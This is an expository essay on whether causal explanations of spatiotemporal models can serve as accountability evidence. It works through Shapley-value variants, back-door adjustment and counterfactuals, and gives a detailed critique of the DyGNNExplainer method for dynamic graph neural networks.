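# Causal explanations of spatiotemporal models and their use as evidence for accountability

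## What it means to say that something caused a prediction

A spatiotemporal model is a trained model whose input varies over time and across places, objects or network links. The input may be payments between accounts, vehicles in traffic or the electrical signal of a heart. An explainer is a method that takes such a model (the target model) and one of its predictions, and returns the parts of the input that supposedly account for that prediction. It often gives each part an attribution, which is a number for that part's share. Some explainers are said to return parts that caused the prediction and did not merely accompany it. This claim matters most after something has gone wrong, when a court, an investigator or an injured person wants to establish what a system did, why, and who must answer for it. Accountability evidence is material that lets an outsider establish these things. Whether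 a causal explanation can serve as accountability evidence depends on what "cause" means in it.

Suppose a city has 200 road sensors, each of which reports the average speed of passing cars every five minutes. A model receives the last hour of readings, twelve from each sensor and 2,400 in all, and a map of which sensors are next to each other. It predicts the speed at one junction half an hour ahead. At eight o'clock on a Tuesday it predicts 14 km/h, and someone wants to know why it made that prediction.

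They could be asking what varies with the forecast, which can be answered from records alone. Over many mornings, low forecasts for the junction coincide with low readings on the ring road, and also with rain and school terms.

Someone who asks what caused a forecast may instead be asking which inputs, if altered, would change it. An analyst can test this by keeping the model fixed, replacing the ring-road speed readings with higher ones and running the model again. If the forecast changes, those readings are a cause of it within the model.

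Or they want to know what would have changed the real outcome. For example, would cars have moved faster through the junction if fewer of them had used the ring road? This question is about a cause in the world, and rerunning the model cannot answer it without further assumptions.

What caused a prediction is easy to confuse with what causes the outcome in the world, because both questions are about the effect of changing something. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which raising ice cream sales in the data raises the predicted number of drownings, although ice cream sales do not cause drownings. The paper also proves that, under four conditions, an input has a non-zero average effect on the prediction if and only if it is a direct cause of the outcome. The data must mirror the causal structure exactly,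 the model must reproduce the conditional probabilities in the data precisely, no variable may go unobserved, and no input may be a consequence of the outcome.

These conditions are hard to meet in a road network. The causal reading fails altogether if a direct cause has neither a measured cause nor a measured effect among the inputs. A traffic light failure ten minutes from now is such a cause, because nothing in the past hour's speeds reflects it. Even where the theorem holds, it covers only direct causes, so a bottleneck whose whole effect passes through other measured points gets a value of zero.

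### Interventions, confounders and counterfactuals

Most of this literature uses notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* lists his three levels. Seeing is P(y|x), the probability of y when one observes x. Doing is P(y|do(x)), the probability of y when one sets X to x. Imagining is P(y_x|x′, y′), the probability that y would have followed from x, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred. The levels apply to both models and the world, since one can intervene on a program as well as on a road, and imagine how either might have turned out differently.

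Doing and imagining both require a structural causal model. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) defines this as a set of background variables determined by factors outside the model, a set of modelled variables, and a function for each modelled variable that gives its value from the other modelled variables and the background variables. The model's graph has an arrow to each modelled variable from every variable its function uses. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) defines an intervention, do(X = x), as replacing the function for X with the constant x and leaving every other function unchanged.

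A small example shows why seeing that a variable has some value can support a different prediction from setting it to that value. Suppose it rains on half of all evenings. Traffic on a certain road is heavy on 90% of wet evenings and 10% of dry ones. The city centre jams on 80% of wet evenings and 20% of dry ones, however heavy the traffic on that road. Rain is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things vary together even if neither affects the other. Among evenings with heavy traffic on the road, 90% are wet, so the centre jams on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of them. Among evenings with light traffic, the figure is 26%. Someone who mistook this difference for an effect of the road's traffic might close the road, but that would not reduce the jams.

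The back-door formula corrects the error:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z)

It averages the probability of Y over the states z of the confounder, weighting each state by how often it occurs overall, not by how often it occurs alongside X. Here that gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% for both heavy and light traffic, so traffic on the road has no effect on Y.

The formula is valid only if Z blocks every path through which a common cause connects X with Y and includes no consequences of X. *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* uses small graphs to show the two classic mistakes. Adjusting for something that lies between X and Y (X → C → Y) hides the effect one is looking for, while adjusting for a common consequence (X → C ← Y) creates an association that was not there. One cannot tell from the data which graph applies. According to *Causal attribution from retrospective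 data in Canada's woodland caribou system*, getting from what was observed to what an intervention would do requires either an experiment or a causal diagram that someone has to defend.

A counterfactual is about one particular instance. Suppose that last Tuesday it rained, traffic on the road was heavy and the centre jammed. We can ask whether the centre would still have jammed if the traffic had been light. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) defines "Y would be y, had X been x" as true when replacing the equation for X with X = x and solving the model gives Y = y. The background values stay as they were that Tuesday, so it still rains. In this example, traffic on the road plays no part in the jam, so the centre would still have jammed.

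A trained model is a structural causal model whose equations are all known, because they are its code and weights. Replay, which means running the same model again on a recorded or deliberately altered input history, therefore answers counterfactuals about the prediction exactly, provided that somebody kept the model and the input. Nobody has such equations for the road itself, so counterfactuals about the road have to be answered with a model of it. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) points out that every structural equation model determines the truth value of every counterfactual sentence, so even a wrong model of the road will produce definite, and wrong, answers.

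### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Changing one input at a time shows no effect when each of two inputs is enough on its own to produce the prediction. If a model predicts a jam whenever either of two sensors shows heavy traffic, and both do, changing one sensor's reading does not change the prediction. Shapley values avoid this problem because they are calculated from the effects of changing groups of inputs. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in cooperative game theory in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earns together. They became a default tool in machine learning after 2017, when Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published the method and software known as SHAP.

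The Shapley value of input i is

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of all n inputs, S ranges over every group of inputs that excludes i, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The first bracket is a weight. The sum equals the average change in the expected output when i is revealed, if the inputs are revealed one by one in random order. The attributions always add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

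Suppose two road sensors, A and B, read 1 for heavy traffic and 0 for light. Each reads 1 half the time, and they agree 90% of the time. So both read 1 with probability 0.45, both read 0 with probability 0.45, and each mixed case has probability 0.05. The model outputs A's reading and ignores B. This morning both sensors read 1, so the output is 1. Its average is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the sensors.

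With two inputs, each weight is ½. The remaining term, v, depends on how we fill in the missing reading of A when only B is known. We can draw it either from its conditional distribution, that is, from the mornings on which B read 1, or independently of B, from all mornings. On 90% of the mornings when B read 1, A did too.

| Sensors known | v, missing sensor drawn conditionally | v, missing sensor drawn independently |
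|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

With conditional filling-in:

φ_A = ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.9) = 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.3

φ_B = ½ × (0.9 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.2 + 0 = 0.2

With independent filling-in:

φ_A = ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

φ_B = ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0

Both pairs add up to 0.5, as they must, but only one gives two fifths of the credit to a sensor that the model never uses.

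The city cannot learn from either pair whether closing the road at A would ease traffic. If it closes the road, sensor A reads 0 and the model outputs 0, so the forecast improves at once, but the cars have gone somewhere else, perhaps past B or down a street with no sensor. Every number in the calculation came from the rule "output A" and the frequencies with which A and B read 1. Those frequencies would be the same if cars drove from A to B, if a queue at B backed up to A, or if rain filled both roads. Closing the road at A would have different consequences in these three cases, but the attributions would be the same because they are computed from the same inputs.

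### The dispute over missing inputs

Researchers have studied since 2019 which way of filling in missing inputs is right. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a causal argument for filling them in independently of the known inputs. It distinguishes the true features of an object from the numbers entered into the algorithm. The two road sensors may be connected in many ways in the world, but one can set the algorithm's input for A to 1 without changing its input for B, and the only causal fact that matters is that inputs produce outputs. By the reasoning behind the back-door formula, the missing inputs in this input/output system should keep their ordinary distribution and not be conditioned on the known ones. The paper's own example is the case where the two sensors always agree, in which conditional filling-in gives exactly half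 of the credit to the input the model ignores. The paper also points out that SHAP's theory called for conditional expectations while its software approximated them with independent ones, and argues that the software's version is the correct one.

Janzing and colleagues acknowledge that the output is "not a property of the external world". Their experiments should carry less weight than their argument. They compared both versions on linear functions and took the correct answer to be the coefficient times the input's distance from its mean. The independent version came much closer, but for a linear function that product is the independent Shapley value, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues set out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). So the test confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show which quantity people should want.

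Chen and colleagues reply that the choice between the two versions depends on the purpose. An applicant whom a bank has refused a loan wants to know about the bank's model. Chen and colleagues trained a model of loan default on data from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by both versions, and replaced up to ten features with their averages in ranked order. The predicted risk fell far more when they followed the independent ranking. A biologist wants to know about cells. In a test with real measurements of 1,000 genes and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them, the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 because it spread credit over correlated genes. But it could not have discovered the direction of influence, which the experimenters had fixed in advance by making the response depend on the genes.

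The usual objection to independent filling-in is that it gives the model impossible inputs. In the sensor example, when only B is known and B = 1, it sets A = 0 on half of the draws, though that combination occurs on one morning in twenty. With thousands of correlated readings, most combinations would be ones no road has produced, and a model's output for them may be arbitrary. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both the independent and conditional versions, since the conditional version requires a second model of how the inputs are related, which has its own errors.

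In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) reject the separation on which Janzing's argument rests. They fill in missing inputs from their distribution after an intervention in the real world, P(missing | do(known)), which requires a causal graph of the inputs. For the two sensors, the result depends on that graph. If traffic at B feeds A, setting B to 1 raises the chance that A reads 1 to 0.9, and the attributions are 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B. If traffic at A feeds B, or rain fills both, setting B to 1 doesn't affect A, and the attributions are 0.5 and 0. Each of the rival answers is therefore correct for some road layout. Heskes and colleagues object that the independent version shows only direct effects and omits root causes. For example, a model that predicts bicycle rental from temperature and ignores the season gets the same explanation for a 13 °C day in autumn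 as for one in winter, although that temperature is cold for autumn and warm for winter. Their method includes the causal relations between inputs, but it requires a justified graph and still explains only the prediction.

Researchers have not settled on one version of Shapley values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that the most commonly used software uses the independent version. In the audit *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), human analysts rated as clearest a variant that draws every missing input separately, which also departs furthest from realistic data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that anyone who presents Shapley attributions should name the version. This is a minimum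 for accountability evidence, because an expert who testifies that sensor B contributed 0.2 without naming the version omits an assumption behind that number.

### What time adds

The order of readings in time should help identify causes, since a reading at 8:10 cannot have caused one at 8:00. *Inferring causation from time series in Earth system sciences* (Runge, Bathiany and colleagues, 2019) surveys methods that use this fact. The oldest is Granger causality, which tests whether leaving out the past of one series makes the next value of another harder to predict. In the paper's artificial example, Y affects X in the same time step and Z one step later, and Z affects W in the same step. Lagged correlation links X with Z, though neither affects the other. The Granger test avoids this error but wrongly reports a direct link from Y to W, because it does not account for the present value of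 Z, through which Y affects W. It also misses the effect of Y on X, because it uses only past values to predict X.

Traffic data have all the features that cause such errors. Neighbouring moments are correlated, since a road that is jammed at 8:00 is usually still jammed at 8:05. The Shapley example stays the same if sensor B is renamed "sensor A five minutes earlier", so the earlier reading gets 0.2 or nothing, depending on how missing inputs are filled in. Heskes and colleagues discuss a further variant for causal chains, which reveals inputs only in causal order. It would give the earlier reading 0.4 and the later one 0.1, in keeping with a human tendency to blame the root cause. Traffic data can also have hidden common causes. A rain front that reaches one road at 8:00 and the next at 8:05 produces the same pattern as the first road influencing the second. And if a queue spreads between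 two sensors in less than the five minutes over which they average, cause and effect can fall in the same interval, and the data then don't show which came first.

Runge and colleagues consider the absence of a link a more robust finding than its presence, because it needs weaker assumptions. Ecologists face the same difficulty, and *Biomonitoring 3.0* treats directions inferred from time series as candidate causal claims until someone has independently justified the assumptions about sampling and unmeasured confounders. The same rule would suit an expert report on a traffic model.

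Time also complicates the intervention. Suppose an explainer replaces the jam at 8:00 with free-flowing traffic but leaves the readings from 8:05 onwards unchanged. The result is a valid finding about the model, but the input makes little sense as a history of a road, because the later jam was partly a continuation of the earlier one. *Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) updates the later values. Its method learns a set of hidden factors behind the series and how each depends on earlier ones. It then changes one factor at one moment, leaves everything before that moment unchanged, and recomputes everything after it, while holding the random disturbances at their values in the recorded case. This is Pearl's procedure for computing a counterfactual, except that the equations are learned from data. The answer therefore depends on the learned process as well as the target model,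 and an error in either can change it.

### Necessity and sufficiency

"Caused" can also mean either that a factor was necessary or that it was sufficient. A factor is necessary if the outcome would not have occurred without it, and sufficient if it brings the outcome about on its own. Suppose again that sensors A and B both read 1. If the model predicts a jam only when both read 1, each reading is necessary but not sufficient. If it predicts a jam when at least one reads 1, each reading is sufficient but not necessary. Responsibility is harder to assign in the second case, because the model would still have predicted a jam if either reading alone had been different. This difficulty is one reason Joseph Halpern and Pearl developed a more elaborate formal definition of an actual cause in a particular history.

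Explainers tend to test one or the other. Many learn a mask, a set of weights between 0 and 1 that keep or suppress parts of the input. Some are built for graph neural networks, models in which each node of a network repeatedly combines information from its neighbours. In *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023) distinguish factual from counterfactual methods. Factual methods look for the parts of the input with the most influence on the prediction, while counterfactual methods look for the smallest change to the input that alters the prediction. Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues warn that methods applied after training may pick out features that are only spuriously correlated with the task.

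Ma and colleagues give both notions a probability. Let M mark the segments of a recording that an explainer has selected. Write do(M) for replacing everything outside them with random baseline values, do(M̄) for replacing the selected segments themselves, and ŷ for the original prediction. Then

PS(M) = P( ŷ under do(M) = ŷ | ŷ under do(M̄) ≠ ŷ )

PN(M) = P( ŷ under do(M̄) ≠ ŷ | ŷ under do(M) = ŷ )

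are the probabilities of sufficiency and of necessity. The probability that both events occur together, PNS, measures whether the selected segments are necessary and sufficient at once. In Pearl's original definition, the probability of necessity conditions on what actually happened: given that X was x and Y was y, how likely is it that Y would have been different without x? For one recorded input the actual prediction is certain, so Pearl's version reduces to the plain chance that replacing the segments changes it. The version above conditions on another hypothetical run instead, and the two numbers need not agree. The baseline values also come from a separate normal distribution for every moment and signal. That is independent filling-in again, unrealistic combinations included.

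Their example is a heart recording that a model classifies as showing an infarction. The decisive sign is the ST-elevation, and a matching depression in the opposite leads usually appears with it. They write that either sign alone preserves the prediction, but that masking the elevation flips it and masking the depression does not. Yet masking the elevation leaves the depression in place, and the depression is supposed to be sufficient. Both claims can hold only if the rest of the recording pushes the model away from the diagnosis, so that the depression preserves the prediction when the rest is replaced with neutral filler but not when the patient's real signal remains. Whether a factor is "sufficient" or "necessary" therefore depends on what surrounds it, and anyone who reports such a verdict should also report the surroundings.

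### What accountability asks of an explanation

Explanations for legal purposes have narrower requirements. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), by a working group of legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, examines when and how United States law requires human decision-makers to explain themselves. In this account, an explanation should let an observer tell how far a particular input determined or influenced the output. It should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases had different outcomes or two different-looking cases had the same one.

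They translate this into two technical properties. The explanation must be local, meaning that it explains one decision rather than the system in general. It must also be counterfactually faithful. If income is the stated reason for a refusal, a higher income should lead the system to approve the loan, at least for similar applicants. One can check this by making small changes to the input and comparing the explanation's predictions with the model's. Neither property requires access to the system's internals. For example, one can find out whether race affected a loan decision by changing only the applicant's race and running the system again.

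This standard concerns causes in the model. That is usually enough for a refused loan, because the refusal is itself the injury. But when an ambulance takes a blocked road because of a traffic forecast, the forecast is only one step towards the harm. Someone must also show that a different forecast would have got the patient to hospital in time, and replaying the model cannot show this.

Even when the question is limited to the model, the standard is open to dispute. Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that a system without access to race can reconstruct it from shopping or health data. Independent Shapley values would not detect this, because they always assign zero to an input the model doesn't use. Conditional Shapley values can detect it. Chen and colleagues found, for example, that they gave credit to body mass index in a mortality model that did not include it. But conditional values would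 also flag any system whose legitimate inputs happen to correlate with race, and a defendant could rightly object on that ground.

The working group argues most firmly for keeping records. A doctor can explain a diagnosis years later, from memory if necessary, but an AI system keeps information about its decisions only if its designers arrange it. Designers should therefore store enough data from each decision for someone to reconstruct and probe it later. Statistics on overall performance are easier to collect and sometimes reveal bias that no single case would show, but they cannot establish blame or innocence for a particular decision.

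## Classifying accounts in a changing network: DyGNNExplainer

A payment network is a dynamic graph, meaning that its nodes and links change over time. A bank can store it as a series of snapshots, say one a week, and train a graph neural network to classify each account by whom it dealt with and when. If the model flags an account and the bank freezes it, the holder will want to know which payments led to the flag. *Causality-Inspired Spatial-Temporal Explanations for Dynamic Graph Neural Networks* (Zhao and Zhang, 2024) presents DyGNNExplainer, which explains such models by returning the links that mattered in each snapshot and a weight for each snapshot. Zhao and Zhang describe these explanations as causal. Their financial data come from Elliptic, a public record of Bitcoin transactions in which each node is a transaction, not an account, and each link is a flow of money.

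### The assumed causal graph

The method uses a structural causal model with seven variables. G is the recorded network across all snapshots. It splits into a trivial part T, made up of biases and accidental patterns, and a causal part C. C splits further into a dynamic part D, which is predictable from earlier snapshots, and a static part S, which is independent of them. These parts determine R, the target's numerical summary of the network, and R determines the label Y. For a frozen account, D might be a chain of transfers that grows every week, S a single large deposit, and T the holder's phone bill.

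"Static" is a misleading name here. A standing order that appears in every snapshot is the easiest link to predict from earlier snapshots, so by this definition it would belong to the dynamic part.

Zhao and Zhang assume this graph and don't infer it from data. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards OOD Generalization in Dynamic Graphs via Causal Invariant Learning*, assume the opposite direction for the same type of data, so that hidden causes and a changing environment generate the recorded network. That direction suits claims about the world, since crimes produce payment records. In Zhao and Zhang's graph, the arrows run from the record to its "causal" part, which makes sense as a description of a computation that splits up the record. On that reading, C can contain causes in the model, but the graph doesn't support the claim that these are also causes in the world.

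The case for the method is that a back-door path mixes C's effect with T's. Both come from the same network, so they vary together, and both influence the target's summary. If launderers happen to favour one exchange, for instance, the model's flags will go along with both the laundering and the exchange. Zhao and Zhang write this path as C ← G → T → R → Y and find a similar one from D through S. They then apply the back-door formula twice. With the summation variables filled in, the derivation in their appendix reads:

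P(Y | do(D)) = Σ_S P(Y | do(D), S) P(S | do(D))

= Σ_S P(Y | do(C)) P(S)

= Σ_S P(S) Σ_T P(Y | do(C), T) P(T | do(C))

= Σ_S P(S) Σ_T P(Y | G) P(T)

The first line splits the probability by the state of the static part. The second line uses the fact that setting D does not change S, and treats D and S together as C. The last two lines do the same for T, since C and T together make up G. The resulting formula holds the dynamic part fixed and averages the predictions over every static part and every trivial part, weighted by how common each is.

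The second line is wrong because it replaces observing S with setting it. S and T come from the same network, so observing S gives information about T that setting S does not. Suppose that S and T both involve a certain exchange in half of all cases and neither does in the rest, and that with the given D the target flags an account exactly when both do. Setting D then produces a flag in 50% of cases, but the formula gives 25% because it treats S and T as independent. Averaging over S and T jointly would correct this.

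The error has no practical effect because DyGNNExplainer does not compute the formula. Its training never combines one account's dynamic part with the static and trivial parts of other accounts. The training objectives alone determine what the masks contain, although Zhao and Zhang say that the masks "enable backdoor adjustment".

### How training produces the masks

DyGNNExplainer learns two masks for every snapshot, each with a variational graph autoencoder. This neural network gives every node a position in an abstract space, with some random noise, and calculates from two nodes' positions how likely the link between them is to belong to the explanation. The causal mask separates C from T, and the dynamic mask separates D from S. Both masks are soft, so a payment can belong to several parts. If a payment gets 0.8 in the causal mask and 0.25 in the dynamic one, 0.2 of it is trivial, 0.2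 (0.8 × 0.25) is dynamic and 0.6 (0.8 × 0.75) is static.

Nobody has labelled real payments as trivial, static or dynamic, so the division has to be learned by minimising four quantities, called losses. These losses use the target's two stages. An aggregation function f_a turns the snapshots into a summary, and a classifier f_d turns the summary into a label.

The contrastive loss runs f_a on the full network, on C alone and on T alone, which gives the summaries e, e^C and e^T. For each snapshot t it then takes the logarithm of

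exp(s(e_t, e_t^C)/τ) / [ exp(s(e_t, e_t^C)/τ) + α₁ exp(s(e_t^T, e_t^C)/τ) + α₂ Σ_{k≠t} exp(s(e_t^T, e_k^C)/τ) ]

Here s is the dot product, a measure of similarity, and τ, α₁ and α₂ are constants. The ratio is close to 1 when the target's summary from the causal part alone is nearly the same as its summary from the full network, and its summary from the trivial part is very different. Training should therefore raise the ratio, but this would require a minus sign that is missing from the printed loss, presumably by mistake.

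The dynamic loss measures the distance between f_a's summary of the dynamic part up to snapshot t − 1 and a second network's encoding of the dynamic part at t. A small distance means the dynamic part can be predicted from its own past. No loss measures whether the static part is independent of its past. Zhao and Zhang assume that it is once training has moved the predictable links out of it.

The sparsity loss adds up the shares of the network that the causal and dynamic parts retain, and so discourages large explanations.

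The prediction loss brings in the importance of each time step. For each snapshot the method computes

ΔH_t = f_a(D up to t) − f_a(D up to t − 1)

This is the change in the target's summary when snapshot t is added to the history. Zhao and Zhang call it a causal effect. The method multiplies this effect by an encoding of the static part, gives the product a learned weight, and adds up the weighted products. The classifier f_d predicts a label from the total, and the loss compares that label with the true one, not with the label the target predicted.

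The best results came from weighting the contrastive loss at 1, the sparsity loss at 0.4, and the dynamic and prediction losses at 0.2 each.

### The growing house

Zhao and Zhang illustrate the method on an artificial network containing small "houses", each a square with a triangular roof. The node to explain is the one where a house joins the rest of the network, and the house forms over five snapshots. The method gives these snapshots weights of 0.031, 0.172, 0.225, 0.237 and 0.335. Zhao and Zhang interpret the weights as reflecting how complete the house is. On their reading, the first weight is low because no house is recognisable yet, and the fourth is barely higher than the third because the house gains no links in between. In the last snapshot, the method picks out the house, while OrphicX, an earlier explainer for static networks, includes a link outside it.

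The method forces the weights to add up to 1 even if no snapshot had much effect, so they rank the snapshots without measuring how far any of them moved the prediction. ΔH_t stands for what a snapshot adds, so the formula doesn't compute completeness either. The fourth snapshot adds no part of the house but still gets slightly more weight than the third, which is possible because a repeated pattern can shift the target's summary again. The fourth snapshot's 23.7% is a weight learned in training because it helped to predict the true labels, so it would be false to tell an account holder that week four had a 23.7% share in the decision.

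### Six datasets and the fidelity scores

Four of the six datasets are artificial. DBA-Shapes is a random base network of 300 nodes with 80 houses attached. DTree-Cycles is a tree with six-node rings attached, and DTree-Grid is a tree with 3-by-3 grids attached. In DBA-2motifs, the task is to classify whole networks by whether they contain a house or a five-node ring. The two real datasets are Elliptic, with 203,769 transactions and 234,355 flows, and MemeTracker, which records how 3.3 million websites passed on each other's articles and posts over a year.

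The artificial networks come from standard static benchmarks, so Zhao and Zhang made them change over time. They started from a random node, let links appear one after another with random delays, and took snapshots at delays of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500. They repeated this to obtain 200 sequences. They also made the labels depend on the order in which nodes appear. If the node that connects a house to the base appears first, the top, middle and bottom nodes of the house get the labels 1, 2 and 3. If other nodes of the house appear first, the labels are 4, 5 and 6. Nodes in the base get 0.

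The main result concerns fidelity, which here means the percentage of cases in which the target assigns the same label to the explanation alone as to the full network. Each score is an average of three runs.

| Dataset | DyGNNExplainer | OrphicX | Gem | PGExplainer | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic | 98.7 | 96.1 | 94.6 | 94.1 | 92.4 |
| MemeTracker | 97.4 | 91.9 | 91.0 | 89.2 | 88.2 |
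| DBA-Shapes | 97.8 | 94.3 | 93.6 | 92.9 | 92.1 |
| DBA-2motifs | 96.3 | 91.4 | 90.7 | 88.0 | 86.5 |
| DTree-Cycles | 98.2 | 96.0 | 94.4 | 93.7 | 92.8 |
| DTree-Grid | 94.2 | 90.5 | 87.1 | 85.9 | 85.2 |

DyGNNExplainer scores 2.2 to 5.5 points higher than OrphicX. However, all four rivals are explainers for static networks, and they received every node and link at once, without times. Zhao and Zhang also removed the target model's treatment of time when testing these rivals. The rivals' scores therefore measure agreement with a different model, and the lead doesn't show which method explains the same model better.

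Zhao and Zhang defend this choice of comparison methods by saying, incorrectly, that nobody had explained dynamic graph neural networks before. Xie, Liu and Shen (2022), in *Explaining Dynamic Graph Neural Networks via Relevance Back-propagation*, had already presented DGExplainer, which passes a prediction backwards through the layers of a dynamic model and gives each input a share of it. The 2023 survey by Kakkad and colleagues lists DGExplainer, GCN-SE and T-GNNExplainer.

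### What fidelity leaves out

Even against suitable rivals, a high fidelity score would be weak evidence, because an explanation that keeps the entire network always agrees with the target. *Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks* (2024) criticises fidelity as too easily saturated for this reason, and also measures the size of explanations. Zhao and Zhang plot accuracy against size for two artificial datasets, where DyGNNExplainer is more accurate than OrphicX with fewer links, but they give no such curve for Elliptic. Agreement between labels is also a coarse measure. If the target labels 90% of transactions lawful, an explainer scores 90% even if every explanation it produces leads the target to answer "lawful".

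The score also measures only sufficiency. It doesn't show whether the flag would disappear without the selected payments, which the holder of a frozen account would probably ask first. The contrastive loss partly addresses this, because T is the network with the causal part removed and training pushes T's summary away from C's. But Zhao and Zhang report no test in which they remove the explanation and record the target's output.

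The result of such a test can depend on how links are removed, as Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) show in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* Suppose a node averages messages from three neighbours, so each counts for a third. If an analyst deletes two of the links and the model recalculates the average, the remaining message counts in full. If the analyst only silences the two messages, the remaining one still counts for a third. Di Mauro and colleagues ranked links using each version of removal and scored each ranking with both, on nine datasets. For one type of network, which adds up messages, the versions must agree, and they did in all nine cases. For two other types, how the rankings compared depended on the version used for scoring in 10 of 11 cases. In nine of them, each ranking did better under the version that had produced it.

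DyGNNExplainer multiplies the table of links by a mask, so the result depends on whether the target model recalculates its averages from the masked table, but Zhao and Zhang don't name that model's architecture. Di Mauro and colleagues also cite work from 2026 that constructs high-scoring explanations that don't explain the model at all.

One can instead check whether an explainer finds a planted pattern, such as the house. However, *Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks* points out that a network may rely on a variant or a correlate of the pattern rather than the pattern itself. This is a particular concern with DBA-Shapes, where the target predicts only 40.2% of the true labels. The base contains 300 of the full network's 700 nodes, so if the test nodes are a fair sample, always answering "base" would be right in 43% of cases. A target this inaccurate may have learned little about houses,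 so an explainer that finds the house may be describing the dataset rather than the target.

### An explainer that outperforms its target

Zhao and Zhang also compared the methods' predictions with the true labels. The target is right in 84.3% of cases on Elliptic and 40.2% on DBA-Shapes, while DyGNNExplainer is right in 89.2% and 44.6%. The static explainers reach only 39.7 to 47.8% on Elliptic, which is worse than choosing between its two labels at random, so they (or the simplified target) hardly worked. They could not have done well on DBA-Shapes in any case, because a method without times can't distinguish a roof labelled 1 from a roof labelled 4.

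These accuracies don't fit the fidelity scores. If two sets of labels agree in 98.7% of cases, their accuracies can differ by at most 1.3 points, but on Elliptic they differ by 4.9. On DBA-Shapes the maximum is 2.2 and the difference is 4.4. The two results must therefore come from different outputs or different cases. The fidelity test probably runs the whole target on the masked network, whereas the accuracy test uses the label that f_d gives to the explainer's weighted total. In that case the 98.7% doesn't show that the part of the method that weights the snapshots is reliable.

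That part sometimes contradicts the target model. The target is wrong about 15.7% of the Elliptic transactions. The explainer is 4.9 percentage points more accurate, so it must correct at least 4.9 of those 15.7 points, nearly a third of the errors. These cases matter most for accountability, because someone whose account a bank froze by mistake needs to know why the model was wrong, and a method that gets the right answer reached it differently from the model.

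Zhao and Zhang see the higher accuracy as a merit. They want explanations to agree with real-world facts as well as with the target, and they think that separating trivial from causal links captures the network's development better. They could be right, since the label still comes from the target's own classifier, which may do better with a cleaner summary. The masks would then show developers which links had contributed to the target's errors. But the prediction loss trains the explainer on true labels, which could improve accuracy just as much even if the masks didn't identify those links. Training the explainer without the prediction loss would help to decide between these two possibilities. Zhao and Zhang tested the explainer without the contrastive loss, the dynamic loss or the autoencoder, and each removal lowered the score, but they never removed the prediction loss.

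The two aims conflict whenever the target relies on something it should not. Suppose it flags accounts because they use an exchange popular with migrants. A faithful explanation has to name the exchange, and the contrastive loss favors including it because the target's summary depends on it. But if the exchange does not help predict crime, the prediction loss favors omitting it, and it would count as trivial in Zhao and Zhang's causal graph. The contrastive loss has the larger weight, so the exchange may well stay in the explanation, but nobody has tested this by building a target with a known bias.

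### Access to the target, and intervening on a mask

Zhao and Zhang say they work in a black-box setting, without true labels for the input networks or access to the target's inner workings. Their equations use f_a in three places and f_d in one, and the prediction loss uses true labels. The claim is fair in a narrower sense, because the method doesn't depend on how the two stages work inside. It should therefore suit any dynamic graph network that has them, and once trained it can explain a new transaction that has no label. But an outsider who can only submit a payment history and read the answer could not train it. Training would require the bank to provide the two stages separately, in a form that allows training through them, along with labelled data. The standard of Doshi-Velez and colleagues requires much less, since one can check it by changing an input and rerunning the system.

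Multiplying the network by a mask and rerunning the target is an intervention in the model. It shows what the target would compute if only these links existed, at these strengths. This requires no back-door adjustment, because an analyst who has the target doesn't have to rely on observation and can change C, leave T as it was and rerun the model. The causal graph therefore isn't needed to deal with confounding in the model. It also can't remove confounding in the world, because the record doesn't include everything that drives both payments and crime.

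The masks contribute a choice of links. Training defines C as a small set of links that preserves the target's summary and helps to predict true labels, although the notation do(C) suggests that C existed beforehand and the method found it. With different factors for the four losses, C could be a different set, and do(C) would then be a different intervention. The soft weights make it even harder to say what the intervention represents, because a link at half strength is not a payment of half the amount, and no real account's history contains such a link.

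### Gem, OrphicX and SIG

DyGNNExplainer borrows the distinction between trivial and causal links from two explainers for static networks, Gem (2021) and OrphicX (2022), both by Wanyu Lin and co-workers. As Zhao and Zhang describe it, Gem changes parts of the input, tracks how the target responds and learns to generate small explanatory networks. They object that it treats the parts as independent. This assumption fails when either of two payments is enough for a flag, as it did for the two road sensors. OrphicX avoids the assumption by looking for causes among hidden factors that summarise the network, but a bank can't look up a hidden factor in its records. Of the three methods, Gem comes closest to answering a question that an account holder would understand, namely what the model does when part of the input changes.

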